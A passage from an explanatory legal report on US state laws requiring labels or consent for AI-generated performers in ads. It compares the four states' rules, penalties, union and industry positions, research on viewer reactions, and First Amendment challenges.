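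A diner disappointed by a shrimp dish advertised with an unlabeled AI picture cannot sue under Act 99. Because the act leaves other remedies in place, she may still have a claim under the older consumer-protection law if the picture led her to pay for something she didn't get. The missing label would be a minor part of her case, which would mainly concern whether she got the shrimp shown in the picture.

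District attorneys may be better placed than the attorney general to deal with a single restaurant, but they will have to prove that AI generated or significantly altered the picture and that the picture gave consumers a false perception of the food. Proving the use of AI is difficult when restaurants deny it, and a prosecutor who can prove the false perception could often bring an ordinary false advertising case without it. On 9 November, six weeks before the law was due to take effect, WHYY reported that it was still unclear how officials would enforce it.

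## One national campaign under four laws

Suppose a skincare company launches a face cream across the United States in January 2027, when all four laws should be in force. Its agency has made six ads and told the company how it made each one:

- a video in which an AI-generated spokeswoman describes the cream
- a radio spot with an AI-generated voice
- a billboard of an AI-generated model with the cream on her cheek
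- a video of a human actor, with AI dubbing his English lines into Spanish
- a video that uses AI to imitate a famous film star
- an AI-generated picture of the jar, with no person in it.

The table shows what the company must do for each ad. "Label" means a disclosure in the ad itself.

| Ad | New York | California | Hawaii | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokeswoman (video) | Label | Label | Nothing | Label only if she misleads buyers about the cream |
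| Generated voice (radio) | Nothing | Spoken label | Nothing, unless it copies a real person's voice | Spoken label only if it misleads buyers about the cream |
| Generated model (billboard) | Probably a label | Uncertain, probably nothing | Nothing | Label only if her skin misleads buyers about the cream |
| Dubbed actor (video) | Probably nothing | Nothing if AI only translates | Uncertain, so get his written consent | Label only if the dubbing misleads buyers about the cream |
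| Imitated film star (video) | Written consent | Consent | Written consent | Written consent, and perhaps a label |
| Jar (picture) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Uncertain, so a label is advisable |

In New York, California and Pennsylvania, the consent rules for the film star come from publicity laws, not the new AI laws. Her ad is the only one that all four states treat in much the same way.

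### Where the answers differ

**The spokeswoman** needs a label in New York and California because she looks real, doesn't exist and delivers the sales message. Hawaii requires nothing because she imitates nobody. If the agency made her from photographs of a real model and people can recognize the model, the company needs the model's written consent in Hawaii and may no longer need a label in the other two states.

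The spokeswoman's script can describe the cream, but it shouldn't have her claim that the cream cleared up her skin. A federal rule bans invented testimonials, even labeled ones, and Croke Fairchild warns that the possible penalties are much higher than New York's.

**The billboard** raises a problem specific to skincare because shoppers may take the model's smooth cheek as evidence of what the cream does, even though the cream has never touched it. Pennsylvania's act covers false impressions of a product's "nature, origin or authenticity", so the company could argue that the act does not cover effectiveness. A prosecutor could reply that a cream that removes wrinkles is different in nature from one that only moisturizes. The same dispute could arise over the spokeswoman's face.

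California's law probably doesn't cover the billboard if it is a printed picture, because the definition of an advertisement refers to "audio, video, or audiovisual" messages. If the billboard is digital and the model turns her head and smiles, the ad would be a video and the company would need a label.

**The radio spot** is exempt in New York but not in California. California defines a clear disclosure as one that a reasonable consumer would "notice, read, and comprehend", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. The definition also takes the medium into account, so the label on a radio ad should be spoken, even though the definition includes the word "read".

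Hawaii's law could also apply if the agency bought the voice from a software company that cloned it from a particular actor, and listeners can identify her. The spot would then need her written permission, and the agency should ask the software company for a copy.

An exemption that covers **the dubbed actor** can matter more in one state than in another. New York exempts ads that use AI only to translate a human performer. Croke Fairchild points out that an ad loses this exemption if AI also generates other elements, such as Spanish writing on the jar. Losing it would rarely matter in New York, because a recognizable actor needs no label there anyway.

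In California, however, a voice alone can be a synthetic performer. If the Spanish voice does not sound like the actor or anyone else in particular, the company may depend on the translation exemption, which it could lose by using AI to redraw the jar. A designer could avoid this problem by changing the writing on the jar by hand.

Hawaii's enacted text has no translation exemption. If the agency clones the actor's own voice, the Spanish soundtrack contains a realistic imitation of him saying words he never recorded. The company could argue that the act does not apply because he appeared in the video. He could answer that he did not perform on the soundtrack, which is itself a sound recording. A sentence in his contract allowing AI dubbing would avoid this dispute.

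In Pennsylvania, the accuracy of the translation matters. If the actor says the cream contains plant extracts but the Spanish voice says it is made entirely from plants, AI has created a false impression of the product.

The film star's signed permission should cover all four states. California does not require written consent, but the company would need to prove that she gave it. Viewers can recognize her, so New York and California do not require a label. Pennsylvania might require one even if she has agreed to the video, because some film stars sell their own skincare, and viewers who conclude that this cream is hers would be mistaken about its origin.

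**The picture of the jar** has no person in it, so only Pennsylvania's law could apply. If the picture matches the real jar, the company needs a label only under the broader reading of "false". The sponsor's press release supports that reading. Its example, quoted by Loeb & Loeb, is an AI image "that could lead consumers to believe they are seeing an actual product", which describes this picture. The enacted wording and the bill's history support the narrower reading, but a label would be an inexpensive precaution.

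If the picture shows a heavy glass jar and the company ships a plastic one, the ad needs a label on either reading. Since a label is no defense to a false advertising claim, the company would do better to photograph the jar it actually ships.

### Writing one label for three states

New York, California and Pennsylvania want advertisers to disclose different facts. In New York, the label must convey that a synthetic performer is in the ad. California requires wording close to one of two phrases about performers. Pennsylvania requires a statement about AI content, whether or not anyone appears. A label that works in one state can therefore fail in another:

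| Label | New York | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This performance features a synthetic performer" | Probably enough | Enough | Not enough |
| "No human performer is depicted" | Less certain | Enough, if true | Not enough |
| "AI-generated performer" | Probably enough | Uncertain | Probably not enough |
| "This ad contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence" | Doubtful | Probably not enough | Enough |

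California's first phrase doesn't mention AI, so it can't serve as Pennsylvania's statement. Pennsylvania's statement doesn't mention a performer, so a viewer might think it refers to the bathroom behind the spokeswoman. California's second phrase is less certain to satisfy New York's law because it describes what the ad lacks rather than what it contains, but most viewers would probably understand it with a woman plainly on screen.

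A combined label for the spokeswoman's video could read:

> This ad features a synthetic performer and contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence.

The first half of the label meets New York's requirement almost word for word. It differs from California's first phrase only in using "ad" instead of "performance", so it should count as "substantially similar". The second half uses Pennsylvania's wording in full. No court or attorney general has approved this label, but it seems to include everything the three states require.

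To meet Pennsylvania's display rules, the most detailed of the three, the label should be part of the picture and appear as soon as the spokeswoman does. It must also be large enough, and stay on screen long enough, for an ordinary viewer to read all 17 words.

The 17-word label would take about seven seconds to read aloud, nearly half of a 15-second radio spot, and drivers passing a billboard would have little chance of finishing it. Neither ad is likely to need the whole label. If the radio spot is accurate about the cream, "This performance features a synthetic performer" is enough for California. The New York billboard can leave out Pennsylvania's wording because it appears only in New York.

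The combined label would also be wrong on some of the other ads. The picture of the jar has no performer, so it should carry only the second half of the label. The dubbed actor is real, so calling him synthetic would be untrue. The film star is also real, and a label does not replace her consent.

### What the mistakes could cost

New York's law does not specify whether each ad or each placement of an ad counts as a violation. Suppose the company forgets to label three ads in New York: the spokeswoman's video, a shorter cut of it, and the billboard. If each ad counts as one violation, the penalty is $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other two, or $11,000 in all. If each placement counts and the three ads run in 50 places, the penalty is $1,000 plus 49 times $5,000, or $246,000.

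The other states' laws leave similar questions open. The next table applies their penalty rates to the same numbers of violations. The totals for New York assume that the higher penalty applies from the second ad onward, even if the state brings all the violations in one case.

| State | Amount for each violation | Three violations | Fifty violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $1,000, then $5,000 | $11,000 | $246,000 |
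| California | Up to $2,500 | Up to $7,500 | Up to $125,000 |
| Pennsylvania | Up to $3,000 | Up to $9,000 | Up to $150,000 |
| Hawaii | Up to $25,000 per ad | Up to $75,000 | Up to $1.25 million |

These figures are for different violations. New York and California penalize a missing label on a synthetic performer, while Pennsylvania's fine applies only if the ad also gives a false impression of the product. In Hawaii, the money goes to the person in the ad, and only if the company had no permission. Hawaii's last figure is also the least likely, because the limit applies "per advertisement", and that phrase does not naturally mean every place an ad appears.

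Three unlabeled ads could cost a combined $27,500 across New York, California and Pennsylvania, if each ad counts once and Pennsylvania's law applies. In Hawaii, a single video imitating someone without permission could cost $25,000.

Even $25,000 may be too low for a film star, but she can claim her actual losses instead, which might include the fee she would normally charge to promote a face cream. The $25,000 is likely to matter more to people who could not have charged much.

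Violations can lead to criminal charges and private lawsuits as well as fines. In California, breaking the labeling law is a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, according to a legislative analysis of SB 1050. Jail for a forgotten caption seems very unlikely. Private lawsuits are a more realistic worry for a large company, because defending one can cost more than the $7,500 penalty.

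### Label everywhere, make state versions, or hire people

The simplest choice is to put the same label on the spokeswoman's video nationwide. The company then has one file to check, and it doesn't matter who shares the video or where. But the label takes up screen space and may affect sales, including in the many states that don't require one.

But labeling everything would be a mistake. Before California's bill passed, TechNet argued that labels on ordinary creative content dilute the disclosure "where it actually matters". TechNet offered no evidence in its letter, and its members would benefit from fewer labels, but the concern is reasonable. If the company puts an AI notice on every retouched photograph, shoppers have less reason to notice the one on the spokeswoman. The company may also assume it has dealt with every legal risk, when a label doesn't replace consent to use the film star's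 likeness or excuse a false claim about wrinkles.

Making state versions of the ad would let the company show an unlabeled spokeswoman outside New York and California, which together have about a sixth of the country's population. This works well for billboards and fairly well for local radio, but not for a national television broadcast, a magazine, or a podcast that listeners download once and play anywhere.

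Online ads are in between. A platform can aim an ad at people in particular states, but its location data is imperfect, and people travel. Someone who lives in New Jersey may open the app on a train into Manhattan. Viewers can also send the video to friends in California.

Making separate versions of an ad for different states creates another risk in New York, where the duty to disclose depends on actual knowledge. A company that labels its New York version knows that the spokeswoman is synthetic, so it could hardly claim ignorance if it sent the unlabeled file to a New York station by mistake.

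The company could instead hire a human spokeswoman. It would pay for her time and a studio, and pay again whenever it wanted a new version, but it would need no synthetic-performer label in New York or California. Companies that have signed the actors' union contract for commercials may have less freedom to choose. Croke Fairchild notes that the contract is in some respects stricter about synthetic performers than New York's law, so these companies need to check it before generating a performer.

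If the agency hires a person but then uses AI to perfect her skin, some state laws could still apply. Light retouching should not matter in New York, since she is still recognizable. But in Pennsylvania, an AI edit that removes her wrinkles could count as significant if it misleads buyers about the cream. If the company later uses AI to make her say new lines, it should have her written permission, particularly for Hawaii.

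For this campaign, a mix of policies makes more sense than any single one. The company could label the spokeswoman's video everywhere, use a human announcer on the radio so the spot needs no label in California, and photograph the jar to avoid the uncertainty in Pennsylvania. The billboards can vary by state. The company should get the film star's signature or drop her ad.

### Keeping track of the ads

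Most of the advice from law firms is about finding out what is in the ads before labeling them. Honigman recommends a searchable inventory of the ads that need disclosures and the dates they ran. It also advises keeping the prompts, software versions and supplier contracts. According to PYMNTS's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law Raises Compliance Stakes for Advertisers* (2026), McDermott Will & Schulte gives similar advice and adds that companies should review who is responsible for what under their contracts with agencies and AI suppliers.

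An inventory is especially useful when an ad stays in use for years. The company might reuse the generated model from its billboard in a video two years later, after the people who made her have left. Without a record, the remaining staff might not know that she needs a label.

Croke Fairchild suggests a written check before each ad runs. The reviewer asks whether the ad may contain a synthetic performer, whether an exemption applies, and whether it carries the label. Those questions are enough for New York, but a national campaign needs two more. The first is whether the ad imitates a real person and, if so, where the signed permission is. The second is whether anything AI made or changed could mislead buyers about the product.

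Lawyers also want the agency to give a warranty, or contractual promise, that it has identified any synthetic content. Honigman and Greenspoon Marder recommend adding an indemnity, under which the agency repays the company if the promise is false and the company has to pay a penalty.

A warranty from the agency protects the company more in some states than in others. If the agency promises that the spokeswoman is human and the company believes it, the company lacks the actual knowledge that New York requires. According to Stanciuc, Pennsylvania's act covers only advertisers who run a misleading ad knowingly, recklessly or willfully, so an honest belief in the agency's promise should protect the company there too. In California, an honest mistake may not be a defense, so the company might have to pay the fine and then recover the money from the agency, if the agency can afford it.

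Influencers need similar terms because they often make their own ads. A company might pay someone to review the cream and then find that her video includes an AI-generated dermatologist. Honigman recommends training influencers in the disclosure rules, approving posts made with generative tools before they appear, and keeping the right to audit and correct posts. That is a lot of work for a campaign with hundreds of small influencers. It would be easier to forbid generated people and voices in paid posts unless the company has agreed to them.

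The Interactive Advertising Bureau published a voluntary disclosure framework in January 2026. It recommends disclosure when AI could mislead consumers about authenticity, identity or what an ad represents, but not for every routine use in production. It combines visible notices with machine-readable information.

The framework can help a company decide what to do in states without a rule, but it is not a safe guide to New York or California. Even if a company reasonably concludes that its spokeswoman misleads nobody about anything important, it would still have to label her in both states, because her presence in the ad triggers their laws. The framework is closer to Pennsylvania's approach, although Pennsylvania's approach concerns the product rather than the identity of the people in the ad.

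### Labels from platforms and AI tools

Social media platforms have their own labels for AI content. Facebook and Instagram have used "AI info", for example, and TikTok has used "AI-generated". An advertiser should not assume that either label satisfies the state laws.

Neither label mentions a performer, so both probably fail in California and are doubtful in New York. Neither uses Pennsylvania's statement. If a platform displays its label beside the video instead of within it, the label may also fail Pennsylvania's rule on permanence. A label that viewers can find only by opening a menu would not be conspicuous anywhere.

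California's AI Transparency Act requires AI tools to offer an optional visible notice that is more durable. The notice must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*, and Pennsylvania uses the same phrase for its own label. Such a notice might be permanent enough for Pennsylvania, but the company would still have to check its wording and whether viewers could easily see it.

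Platform labels can also work against an advertiser. When the company's marketing staff tick a box to tell a platform that the spokeswoman is AI-generated, they create a dated record of what they knew. If the video then runs in New York without a proper label, that record would be useful evidence for the attorney general.

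## Whether the laws are meant to discourage AI performers

Some coverage treats the label laws partly as job protection for actors. When New York's law took effect in June, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News grouped it with state laws aimed at "boosting job security for real humans" or limiting the risks of AI. If that is right, the labels are meant both to inform viewers and to discourage advertisers from replacing actors.

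Politicians in New York and California and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have talked openly about the aim of discouraging AI performers, although the laws are written in the language of consumer protection.

### What the supporters said

SAG-AFTRA sponsored California's bill, and Governor Newsom signed it at the union's headquarters. The headline of his announcement called it a law "to protect workers" before mentioning disclosure. In the same announcement, Senator Ashby said the law would protect consumers from false advertising while "disallowing AI to replace real people". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the union had helped write the bill. In a post quoted in MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026), Newsom presented the law as a response to the risks of AI, "including by protecting workers".

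Ashby's phrase misdescribes SB 1050, since an advertiser can replace every actor it employs as long as it labels the results. But the phrase is good evidence of what she hoped the law would do. She made the point more carefully in April, in a comment that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed, arguing that the lack of transparency "threatens California's entertainment workforce" as well as deceiving consumers. She was assuming that synthetic performers take work from actors more easily when nobody has to disclose them. SAG-AFTRA told the same committee that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing human performers.

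The union was the biggest supporter of New York's law, but its letter asking Governor Hochul to sign the bill did not mention jobs. In the letter, *Support S.8420-A (Gianaris)*, Damon and Bennett (2025) wrote that synthetic performers open the door to "fraud, abuse, and exploitation" and that viewers should be able to tell at once whether a performer is real.

Once the law was in force, Rebecca Damon, one of the letter's two signatories, said more directly that its protections "mitigate performance replacement" as well as preventing deception (Hughes, 2026, *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI*). Senator Gianaris, who wrote the law, also told Hughes that he meant it to protect performers from replacement by AI. PYMNTS reported that when Hochul signed it, Gianaris spoke of "protecting the workers who power this industry". The union evidently had two reasons for wanting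 the law, and gave the governor the one that better suited a consumer-protection bill.

### What the laws' wording suggests

As introduced, SB 1050 contained findings about consumers and none about workers. The first, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, was that consumers have a "substantial interest in knowing" when an ad uses a synthetic performer who could pass for a human. The bill also stated that it did not restrict anyone from creating, distributing or showing synthetic content. Loeb & Loeb writes that New York's law likewise "does not prohibit AI in advertising". Neither state sets a minimum number of human performers, charges a fee for using synthetic ones, or requires advertisers to offer parts to actors first.

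However, the findings are weak evidence of motive. They also described the label as a purely factual disclosure consistent with the constitutional protection of commercial speech, so the drafters clearly expected a lawsuit. That gave them a reason to write about consumers, whatever their other aims were.

The exemptions are clearer evidence that the laws were not written mainly for actors. New York lets advertisers replace a radio announcer with a generated voice without disclosing it. Both states exempt AI translation, although dubbing is also work for actors. Neither state requires a label on a digital replica, even though an advertiser with a replica can keep making commercials after a single day of filming. Some of these gaps are concessions to the industry, but the union's allies accepted them.

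The trigger for the duty to disclose suggests that the laws are meant to discourage AI performers. In both states, the duty depends on whether a generated figure is doing what a human performer could have done, and it applies even if nobody is misled about the product. That fits the union's worry about replacement better than the FTC's traditional concern with deception. A legislature concerned only with shoppers might have written a law more like Pennsylvania's.

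The claim is therefore partly right. Some of the most important backers of the New York and California laws hoped that labels would make synthetic performers less common, though labels can do this only if viewers or advertisers react to them. Other supporters seem to have cared mainly about disclosure.

### Hawaii and Pennsylvania

Hawaii's Act 247 protects performers but doesn't discourage synthetic ones, because it requires consent only for imitating a real person. If a retired tennis champion refuses to appear in a lemonade ad, the drinks company can generate an athlete who doesn't resemble any real person and show him without a label. By making imitation more expensive, the act may make synthetic performers slightly more attractive to advertisers.

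Pennsylvania's law supports the claim even less. Its sponsor, Senator Pisciottano, said consumers deserve to know if a company is using AI to create "a false impression", as Stanciuc reported. A Pittsburgh furniture shop could replace all its human models with AI-generated ones without labeling its ads, as long as the ads showed the sofas accurately.

### The union's case for a label

SAG-AFTRA's main argument, in its statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, is that "people deserve to know who is selling to them". On this view, viewers can have good reason to want the information even if it reveals nothing about the product. For example, some shoppers care whether eggs come from caged hens, though the eggs may taste the same, and they can act on that preference only if the carton is labeled. The committee similarly thought consumers might want to consider whether a company uses real people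 in its ads when they decide what to buy. It also suggested that synthetic performers can be deceptive in themselves, because they can look flawless in a way no real person could.

If this is right, informing consumers and protecting jobs conflict less than critics suggest. The label can help actors only if enough viewers care whether a performer is human; otherwise, advertisers will add the caption and keep using AI performers. But if many viewers care enough to change what they buy, the information is relevant to their decision, which is roughly what the FTC means by "material".

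However, people may react to a label because they take it as a warning that something is wrong with the product. An actor would still benefit from the lost sale, but the shopper would have made a worse decision.

The union's second argument concerns consent. Crabtree-Ireland said the law was part of an effort to ensure that companies don't use AI "at the expense of human creativity and consent". Developers train generative systems on enormous collections of human work, so a synthetic performer may draw on thousands of real performances. None of the original performers is recognizable in the result, so none is likely to have a claim under a publicity law. This is a serious complaint, but a label does little to address it, because advertisers can add one without paying those performers or asking their permission.

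BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation programs for advertisers and does not represent actors, also supported the label. It wrote in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* that New York's law would help protect consumers through transparency.

### The advertising industry's case against it

The trade associations' best argument is about uncertainty. Anderson made it for the 4As, the advertising agencies' trade association, in *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope*, which discussed the January 2025 bill that New York later replaced. She argued that the bill's definition could cover computer animation, digital compositing and even autotune, which human artists have long used without misleading anyone. The bill also barely explained what "conspicuous" meant. An agency that can't tell whether an ad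 needs a label has to add one that may be unnecessary or risk a penalty.

The exemptions in the replacement bill addressed some of these objections. The New York State Broadcasters Association welcomed such changes but was still worried about the broad definition, according to ABC News. The enacted text did not resolve that concern or make clear what "conspicuous" means.

Anderson's other main objection was cost. Without a single federal standard, she wrote, agencies would have to produce New York versions of national campaigns with money that could have gone into creative work. But a company can put the same caption on its ads everywhere, so the larger expense is finding out which ads need one. TechNet made the related point in its June letter on the California bill that brands may launch several campaigns a day and cannot instantly withdraw ads that automated systems have placed on thousands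 of pages.

The letter called the danger of too many labels "label fatigue" and gave two examples of ads that TechNet thought should not need a label. One had blurry AI-generated figures in the background, and the other had an AI-generated hand that accurately modeled the product. The hand is a good example, because a shopper looking at a watch learns almost nothing from being told that the wrist is artificial. The letter said that courts have recognized label fatigue but did not name a case.

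The industry accepted some kinds of disclosure. TechNet agreed that labels are appropriate where there is a real risk of confusion, and wanted advertisers to have more choice about how to provide them. Anderson noted that the 4As had started a working group in late 2024 on common standards for disclosing AI and recording where content comes from.

Her weakest argument was that the union's contract for commercials already dealt with the problem. The contract deals with consent and pay, including payments to a pension fund, which give viewers no information about a performer. It also binds only the companies that have agreed to it.

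### A label only for customers and experts

In May the Reason Foundation proposed a narrower rule for California. It accepted that failing to disclose a synthetic performer can mislead people, but wanted the state to require a label only when an ad looks like a genuine testimonial or professional endorsement, for example of a prescription drug or legal service. Viewers of such ads may rely on the speaker's experience or qualifications, which a synthetic performer doesn't have.

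Under this rule, the computer-generated woman pouring detergent would need no label, but an invented lawyer recommending a firm would. The rule's main appeal is that it would treat generated performers the same as hired ones.

If the only concern is that viewers may trust a false customer or a false expert, it is hard to explain why a generated shopper needs a caption and an actor hired to play one does not. That difference, and California's refusal to limit the label to deceptive uses, make sense if viewers have a right to know whether they are watching a human, as Newsom argued, or if the purpose is to protect the actor's job.

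The proposal would do less than it seems to as a replacement for SB 1050. A federal rule already bans invented customer testimonials, even labeled ones, so requiring a label would add little. The part about professionals would be more useful, and it resembles the rule in Hawaii's last Senate draft.

### How viewers react to AI labels

Whatever legislators intended, labels will discourage the use of synthetic performers only if they make ads less effective or harder to produce. The most relevant findings come from experiments on news pictures, faces, social media posts and chatbots. These experiments show how people react to AI labels in general, but they did not test the wording that New York or California requires, or measure product sales.

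The clearest sign that disclosure could hurt advertisers comes from 13 experiments by the researchers Schilke and Reimann. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI labels in social media, summarizes them. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The mandatory result matters for the state laws because advertisers might hope that viewers would not hold a compulsory label against them.

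Lower trust does not necessarily change what people do. In other research that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that gave only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Another study in the review found that labels made no significant difference to the engagement people reported. This matters to advertisers because a viewer might think slightly less of a furniture company for using a synthetic performer and still click on its ad.

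The stated reason for using AI also affects how people react. Li and Lu, whose work the same paper describes, found that people reacted better to AI-generated news images when told the images protected someone's privacy than when told they saved money or when given only a plain disclaimer. The generated images still reduced trust in the organization compared with photographs. Most advertisers could not honestly claim to be protecting anyone's privacy, and the state laws call for the plain disclaimer.

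A label can also change how people respond to a face. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) measured electrical activity in the brain while people looked at labeled faces. The researchers kept the faces' appearance constant and made some of the labels wrong to separate the effect of a label from the effect of an incorrect one. The labels affected brain responses associated with categorizing and reassessing a face, but not a later response associated with emotion. This suggests that viewers use the label as information and do not simply react against it, which supports the consumer argument, but it does not show that labels change what people buy.

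*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A label saying only that the system was AI made no significant difference to any of the perceptions measured, and every difference was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. Labels that explicitly warned about flattery lowered people's trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and had limited effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

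The null result may not apply to commercials, because chatbot users presumably already know they are using a machine, while viewers of an ad often don't know that a performer is synthetic. The comparison between the labels is still useful, because the wording in New York and California identifies a synthetic performer without warning of any danger. That makes it closer to the label that had no effect than to the ones that had a small effect.

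Labels may also affect ads that don't carry them. If viewers get used to seeing a caption on synthetic performers, they may assume that everyone without one is human. An advertiser who illegally omitted the caption would then gain credibility from other companies' honesty. Mistakes could also damage the system. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI images, found that people's trust in the labels was fragile when some of them were wrong. A cautious company that labels human actors as synthetic just in case could therefore make other companies' labels less useful.

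### How advertisers may respond

It is too early to tell whether the laws are leading advertisers to hire more actors. Marketing Brew's *New York now requires disclosure of AI performers in ads* reported that marketers thought New York's law could make labeling a common practice. That would disappoint anyone who wanted the label to deter companies from using AI performers, since a label on a large share of ads is unlikely to embarrass any particular company.

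The law firm Manatt suggests in *New York Synthetic Performer Law* that some advertisers may respond differently, by generating AI "twins" of real models instead of using synthetic performers. A recognizable twin needs no label in New York or California, but it needs the model's consent.

If the label led advertisers to replace synthetic performers with licensed digital twins of real ones, it would still bring back few jobs. Suppose a clothing retailer used to photograph ten models each season and now licenses twins of two of them. Those two have some income and some control over their images, but the other eight have lost their work, as have the makeup artists and photographers.

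### What the union won by contract

SAG-AFTRA has pursued the same goal more directly in its contracts with employers. Its contracts for commercials, which run for three years from April 2025, require employers to pay for using synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA says its members approved them by 96.9% to 3.1%.

Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), the lawyers who negotiated for the advertisers, describe the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*. The charge applies when a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human in a principal on-camera role. The producer must then pay one and a half times the standard session fee, plus contributions to the union's pension and health plans. The calculation also includes fees for the continued use of the commercial if a human in that role would have earned them. The lawyers don't specify who receives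 the session fees when there is no performer to pay.

For example, if the session fee were $1,000 and the contribution rate 23.5%, a human actor would cost $1,235 before any use fees. A synthetic performer in the same part would cost about $1,850. The producer might still save money on filming, but less than a company outside the contract would.

If every performer in a commercial is synthetic, the contract requires only that the producer and the union negotiate in good faith about what contribution, "if any", the producer should make. Replacing the last human in an ad could therefore cost less than replacing the others. The union can try to prevent that in the negotiation, but the contract sets no default price.

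Digital replicas have stricter terms. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025), the producer must give the performer a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica and must get the performer's signed consent. The producer can use the replica in later commercials for which it has not yet hired the performer only if they are for the same advertiser and product line. Producers also cannot count replicas toward the 45 extras the contract covers in a crowd scene.

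A replica also costs one and a half session fees, but Marcus and colleagues note that the producer can credit one of those fees against what it owes for using the commercial. That may give companies under the contract another reason to choose replicas over invented people.

The union went further in its 2026 agreement with film studios and streaming services, which members ratified with 91.4% in favor, according to Screen Daily. The agreement does not cover commercials, but it shows that the union seeks rules openly favoring humans when it can bargain for them. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios accepted a "principle strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

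To meet the "significant additional value" test, a studio has to show what the synthetic performer adds compared with a digital replica of a real actor, not just that it is cheaper than filming one. The studio must also notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If it breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages an actor would have earned. A studio that risked only those wages would lose little by ignoring the rule. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* calls the test very subjective, so its strength will depend on the first few disputes.

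The film agreement's definition is probably narrower than California's, because it does not cover a generated figure if a human provides the voice. The agreement is stricter than the label laws on dubbing. For films that start shooting in or after July 2027, a studio will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub the performance into another language.

These contracts can impose costs and restrictions that no state has tried to put into a label law, but they bind only the companies that sign them. A mattress company that has never signed the commercials contract can generate a spokeswoman with AI without paying or consulting the union.

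## Whether the First Amendment allows a required AI label

A label law makes advertisers say something they might prefer to leave out, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. The New York and California labels will probably survive for most ads, because courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts. The states' case is weaker where a label takes up much of a short ad, and New York may struggle to show that its label does more than satisfy viewers' curiosity.

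No court appears to have ruled on any of the four laws. The best guides are Supreme Court cases on advertising and recent rulings on similar laws.

### The three tests

Advertising is "commercial speech", which the First Amendment protects less strongly than politics or art. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York regulator's ban on ads that encouraged people to use electricity. The Court said states can ban misleading ads outright. To restrict truthful ads for lawful products, a state needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly serve that interest without going much further than necessary.

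Five years later, *Zauderer* set an easier test for required disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact, so a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

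*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed that this test has limits. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no medical license. That requirement probably failed even *Zauderer*'s easier test, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and a clinic's billboard might have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

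| Test | What it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required statements of uncontroversial fact in advertising | A real problem, a reasonable connection to it and no undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Most other limits on truthful advertising | A substantial interest and a close enough fit |
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that single out noncommercial speech for its content | A compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it |

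### Why the choice of test matters so much

The research institute LawAI notes that the outcome of a challenge can depend on which test the court applies. Two rulings from the federal trial court in Manhattan, both about computers and prices, illustrate this.

In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge to a New York law on personalized prices, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The state won before it had to produce any evidence. The required label reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026). Rakoff applied *Zauderer*. He reasoned that shops need the label only when they have set a price that way, so it is always accurate, according to an excerpt from his opinion on the legal blog The Volokh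 Conspiracy (2025).

In September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked a New York law that barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech, applied the stricter test for restrictions and found that the state would probably lose, though she called it a "close call". An AI label law differs from the rent law in other ways, but a state clearly has an easier task when it only requires advertisers to add a fact than when it suppresses speech.

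The retailers have appealed, arguing in the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that *Zauderer* should not apply and that Rakoff chose a test too early. New York responded in February with the Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, does not appear to have ruled yet. Its decision will matter a great deal for the synthetic-performer label, which, like the label in this case, tells customers what a computer did.

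### Whether the label states an uncontroversial fact

California's phrase "no human performer is depicted" is a plain fact if the ad shows only generated people. If a human also appears, the phrase would be false, but the advertiser can use "this performance features a synthetic performer" instead. Rakoff's reasoning fits both states because an advertiser needs the label only when its ad contains a synthetic performer.

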